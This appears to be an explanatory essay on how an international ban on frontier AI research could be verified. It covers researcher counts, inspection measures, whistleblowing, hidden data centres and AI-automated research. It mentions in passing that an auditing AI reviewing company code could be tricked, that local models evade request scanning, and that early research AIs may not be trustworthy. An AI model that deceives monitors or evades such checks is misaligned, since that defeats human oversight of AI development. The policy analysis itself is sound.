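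Barnett's method has some gaps. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and many don't test whether an idea still works in a very large model. Barnett also left out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant. The count treats all innovations as equally important, although a few may account for most of the progress. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would presumably use them more carefully, so some of the innovations might have needed even less computing power.

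Computing needs are also rising. The median hardware used to develop an innovation roughly doubled in power each year, and on that trend would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. Barnett's finding is therefore good evidence that a small team can come up with an important idea, but weaker evidence that it can turn the idea into a better frontier model.

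### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues estimated how many researchers a ban would have to reach by counting the contributors AI companies named for six recent models. OpenAI listed 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, Meta 559 for Llama 3 and DeepSeek 199 for V3. Two other Chinese models brought the total to 2,708. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff.

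A much smaller group may be essential. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Many more people have some relevant skill. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main chip companies, and tens of millions know at least the basics of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

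The relevant number depends on the government's goal. Slowing down an existing laboratory might require stopping only a few dozen people, but preventing a determined state from building a new one means considering everyone that state could recruit and train, which probably includes a good share of the 70,000. The headcounts are from 2025 or earlier, and the companies may have hired more people since.

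### How inspectors would look for banned research

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check whether people are obeying a ban. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, twelve are for watching organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five are for checking what declared chips are doing. The other three aim to keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

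Suppose the engineer's company gives up training and only runs its existing models, which the draft would allow. Inspectors would still regard it as high-risk, because its staff know how to do the forbidden work. The engineer might have to register her research plans before starting, use a work computer with monitoring software, and show inspectors her papers before publishing them. At least five employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that the company was doing no banned research. Inspectors could also interview her, and her government might keep track of where she worked after she left the company.

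Scher gives a precedent for each of the measures that fall on individuals, and points out many of their weaknesses:

| Measure | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can question a facility's staff | A researcher can lie, or may be afraid to talk in front of an official from her own government |
| Lie detectors | The CIA and the National Security Agency test all their staff | Scientists have not established that the tests are reliable |
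| Signed statements | American chief executives must certify their companies' accounts and can be prosecuted for lying | A competent group of cheats will simply sign |
| Registering plans in advance | Ethics boards review studies on people before they start | It is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to |
| Review before publication | The US government can block patents that endanger national security | Computer scientists often work in public, sharing code as they write it |
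| Monitoring work devices | Many companies and classified workplaces already do this | She can use another computer, unless she has to work in a secure room |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 | A secret government project pays no penalties to share |
| Sting operations | Police use them against drug dealers and terrorists | Honest researchers may become suspicious of genuine job offers |

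Signed statements are useful because a prosecutor may find it easier to prove that someone signed a false statement than to prove what an experiment was for, though they will not stop a determined cheat. Registering plans has a similar benefit. Once an engineer has described her project and received approval, she can't easily claim that she worked on a different one because of a misunderstanding.

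Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be most effective against secret projects. The draft would protect whistleblowers better than existing laws. It would cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting, offer asylum to them and their families, and treat retaliation by a government as a violation of the treaty. It does not promise them money, because some governments might see that as paying people to betray their country. Scher's later paper recommends strong incentives and cites the American rewards as a model.

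For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks, such as an AI that reads a company's code and reports only what looks like banned research. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI.

The whitelist would catch some people whom all these measures had missed. If the engineer secretly tested her method on eight chips, she would still need a large cluster to build a powerful model with it. Inspectors there would read her training code and see a technique that was not on the list. This check works without anyone having to confess or inform on a colleague, but it fails if she has access to a large cluster that the inspectors don't know about.

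### What the remaining researchers could do

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If 30,000 people around the world do research that matters to frontier AI, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 full-time researchers.

Even 300 people would outnumber the 199 DeepSeek named for V3, so there would be enough of them to staff a frontier laboratory, but it matters a great deal whether they work in one. The effort of 3,000 people could come from 30,000 hobbyists each spending a tenth of their time on banned research, or from a single government laboratory with 3,000 staff. The hobbyists could do the kind of small experiment that led to many of Barnett's innovations, but they would struggle to share results or test them in large models. The government laboratory might have its own hidden data centre.

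A rough calculation shows how much progress might continue. Assume that methods improved threefold each year before the ban. If progress is proportional to effort, then at 10 percent of the effort, a year's worth of progress takes ten years. But researchers duplicate one another's work, so losing 90 percent of them probably costs less than 90 percent of the progress. One simple way to allow for this is to assume that progress depends on the square root of effort:

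| Effort that remains | Time for one year's progress, if proportional to effort | Fall in computing needs over 20 years | Time for one year's progress, with the square root | Fall in computing needs over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 years | 9-fold | About 3 years | About 1,000-fold |
| 1 percent | 100 years | 1.2-fold | 10 years | 9-fold |

These figures exclude the shortage of chips, which would slow researchers down further, and any help from AI, which would speed them up. They show that even if a ban eliminated 90 percent of the research effort, researchers could still develop methods over a two-decade halt that need a thousandth of the computing power. The coalition could lower its thresholds in response, but it would eventually have to monitor quite ordinary computers.

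Scher calls the guess of 1 to 10 percent informal and speculative, and writes that it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. It is not based on data. Much of the fall would come from companies and investors leaving the field, which is plausible, since chip companies stopped work within days of the American rule in 2022. Governments are less predictable. The Soviet Union, for example, built up a huge biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons. If one government secretly employed 1,000 of the 30,000 researchers, that project would account for more than 3 percent of the original effort, a third of Scher's upper figure.

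### Boundaries, surveillance and secret projects

A fair criticism of the ban is that researchers would not know what it covered. The inventors of the transformer presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. Under the draft, an official would have had to decide whether the transformer was permitted work on a particular application or a dangerous advance in general methods, years before anyone used it to build a chatbot.

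Under the draft, the Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions and revise the categories as the field changed. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could immediately change what the ban covers for up to thirty days. These provisions establish who would draw the line between banned and permitted research, but not where it would fall. Scher's paper on verification does not address that question. One possible test is whether a method still works when applied to a different field. That test would have caught the transformer, but it would also catch many harmless statistical techniques.

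A second worry is that governments would misuse the system. A state that tracks AI researchers, interviews them and reads their files can do the same to people it dislikes for other reasons. Scher admits that governments could use some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people with unmatched power. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight as safeguards.

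That reply will persuade someone who believes superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see the ban as giving up real freedom now for protection against an imaginary danger. The safeguards would also vary by country. An American researcher could challenge her treatment in an independent court, but a Chinese researcher would have little chance of doing so.

Secret government projects may be the draft's greatest practical problem, and Scher agrees that hidden data centres are the hardest challenge. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government that suspected a site could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. But every inspection would need the agreement of the coalition's Executive Council, which would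 start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have only its spies, any defectors and the threat of leaving the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse short-notice inspections, though no state has ever asked for one.

A ban would also stop some safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as work on making AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into popular products, and an official might well have classed it as a dangerous improvement to AI. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition exempt safety evaluations and other work it considered safe. They hope the ban can be narrow, but concede it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

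Some AI companies want to use AI systems to do safety research quickly, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to do safety research may be unable to solve its hardest problems, or may not be trustworthy. If they are right, safety researchers would gain more from the extra decades than they would lose from the restrictions. If safety research depends on studying more capable models, though, they would make less progress in those decades.

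### When AI does the research

Scher's figure of tens of thousands of researchers assumes that people still drive AI progress, which was only partly true by late 2026. That autumn, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, study internal data on its research, and METR reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

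Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. But its models have clearly become better at the kind of work researchers do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models for METR on skills relevant to AI research, which found rapid improvement. In METR's original measurements, the length of tasks the best models could complete, measured by how long they took people, doubled every four months. The new tests include much longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

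People are still better than AI models at judging which research is worth doing. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's benchmark with data OpenAI and Google published on their own research. At 80 percent reliability, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models could manage in practice and 41 times what Google's could.

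Forecasters have nonetheless shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate by predicting that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Even the most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. A forecast that changes this much after one report could easily change back. But if it is roughly right, governments have about a year to put duties on researchers into effect while most of the important work still needs those researchers.

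Automation would weaken those duties. If AI made each of the 3,000 remaining researchers ten times as productive, they would do as much as all 30,000 did before the ban. A government with a hidden data centre might get that much help from AI, but a small illegal group probably could not, since it would lack the thousands of chips that a large company uses to run its AI systems.

The ban would also become harder to enforce if AIs replaced human researchers. A secret project that once needed 200 staff, any of whom might confess, boast or defect, might need only three people and a thousand copies of an AI. Whistleblowers and interviews, which Scher considers well suited to finding secret projects, would lose much of their value. A manager could also get banned work done without persuading an engineer to break the law.

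The draft by Scher and colleagues concentrates on stopping new training because, they wrote, existing systems in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that if systems with that ability appeared before a treaty did, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would be more intrusive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that such systems may already exist. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had passed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

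Scher proposes several measures for that situation. Governments could limit computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data to make it worse at AI research, allow chips to run only approved models, or try to keep capable models from spreading. Each measure has problems. Nobody can yet prove that a model cannot do a particular kind of research, and a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

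A legislature could also make it illegal to tell an AI to do banned research. An engineer would then break the law by typing the request, even if she wrote none of the code. AI companies already scan requests for signs of other forbidden uses, and Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to close monitoring of AI systems than of people. But if the engineer runs a downloaded model on her own computer, no company sees her request.
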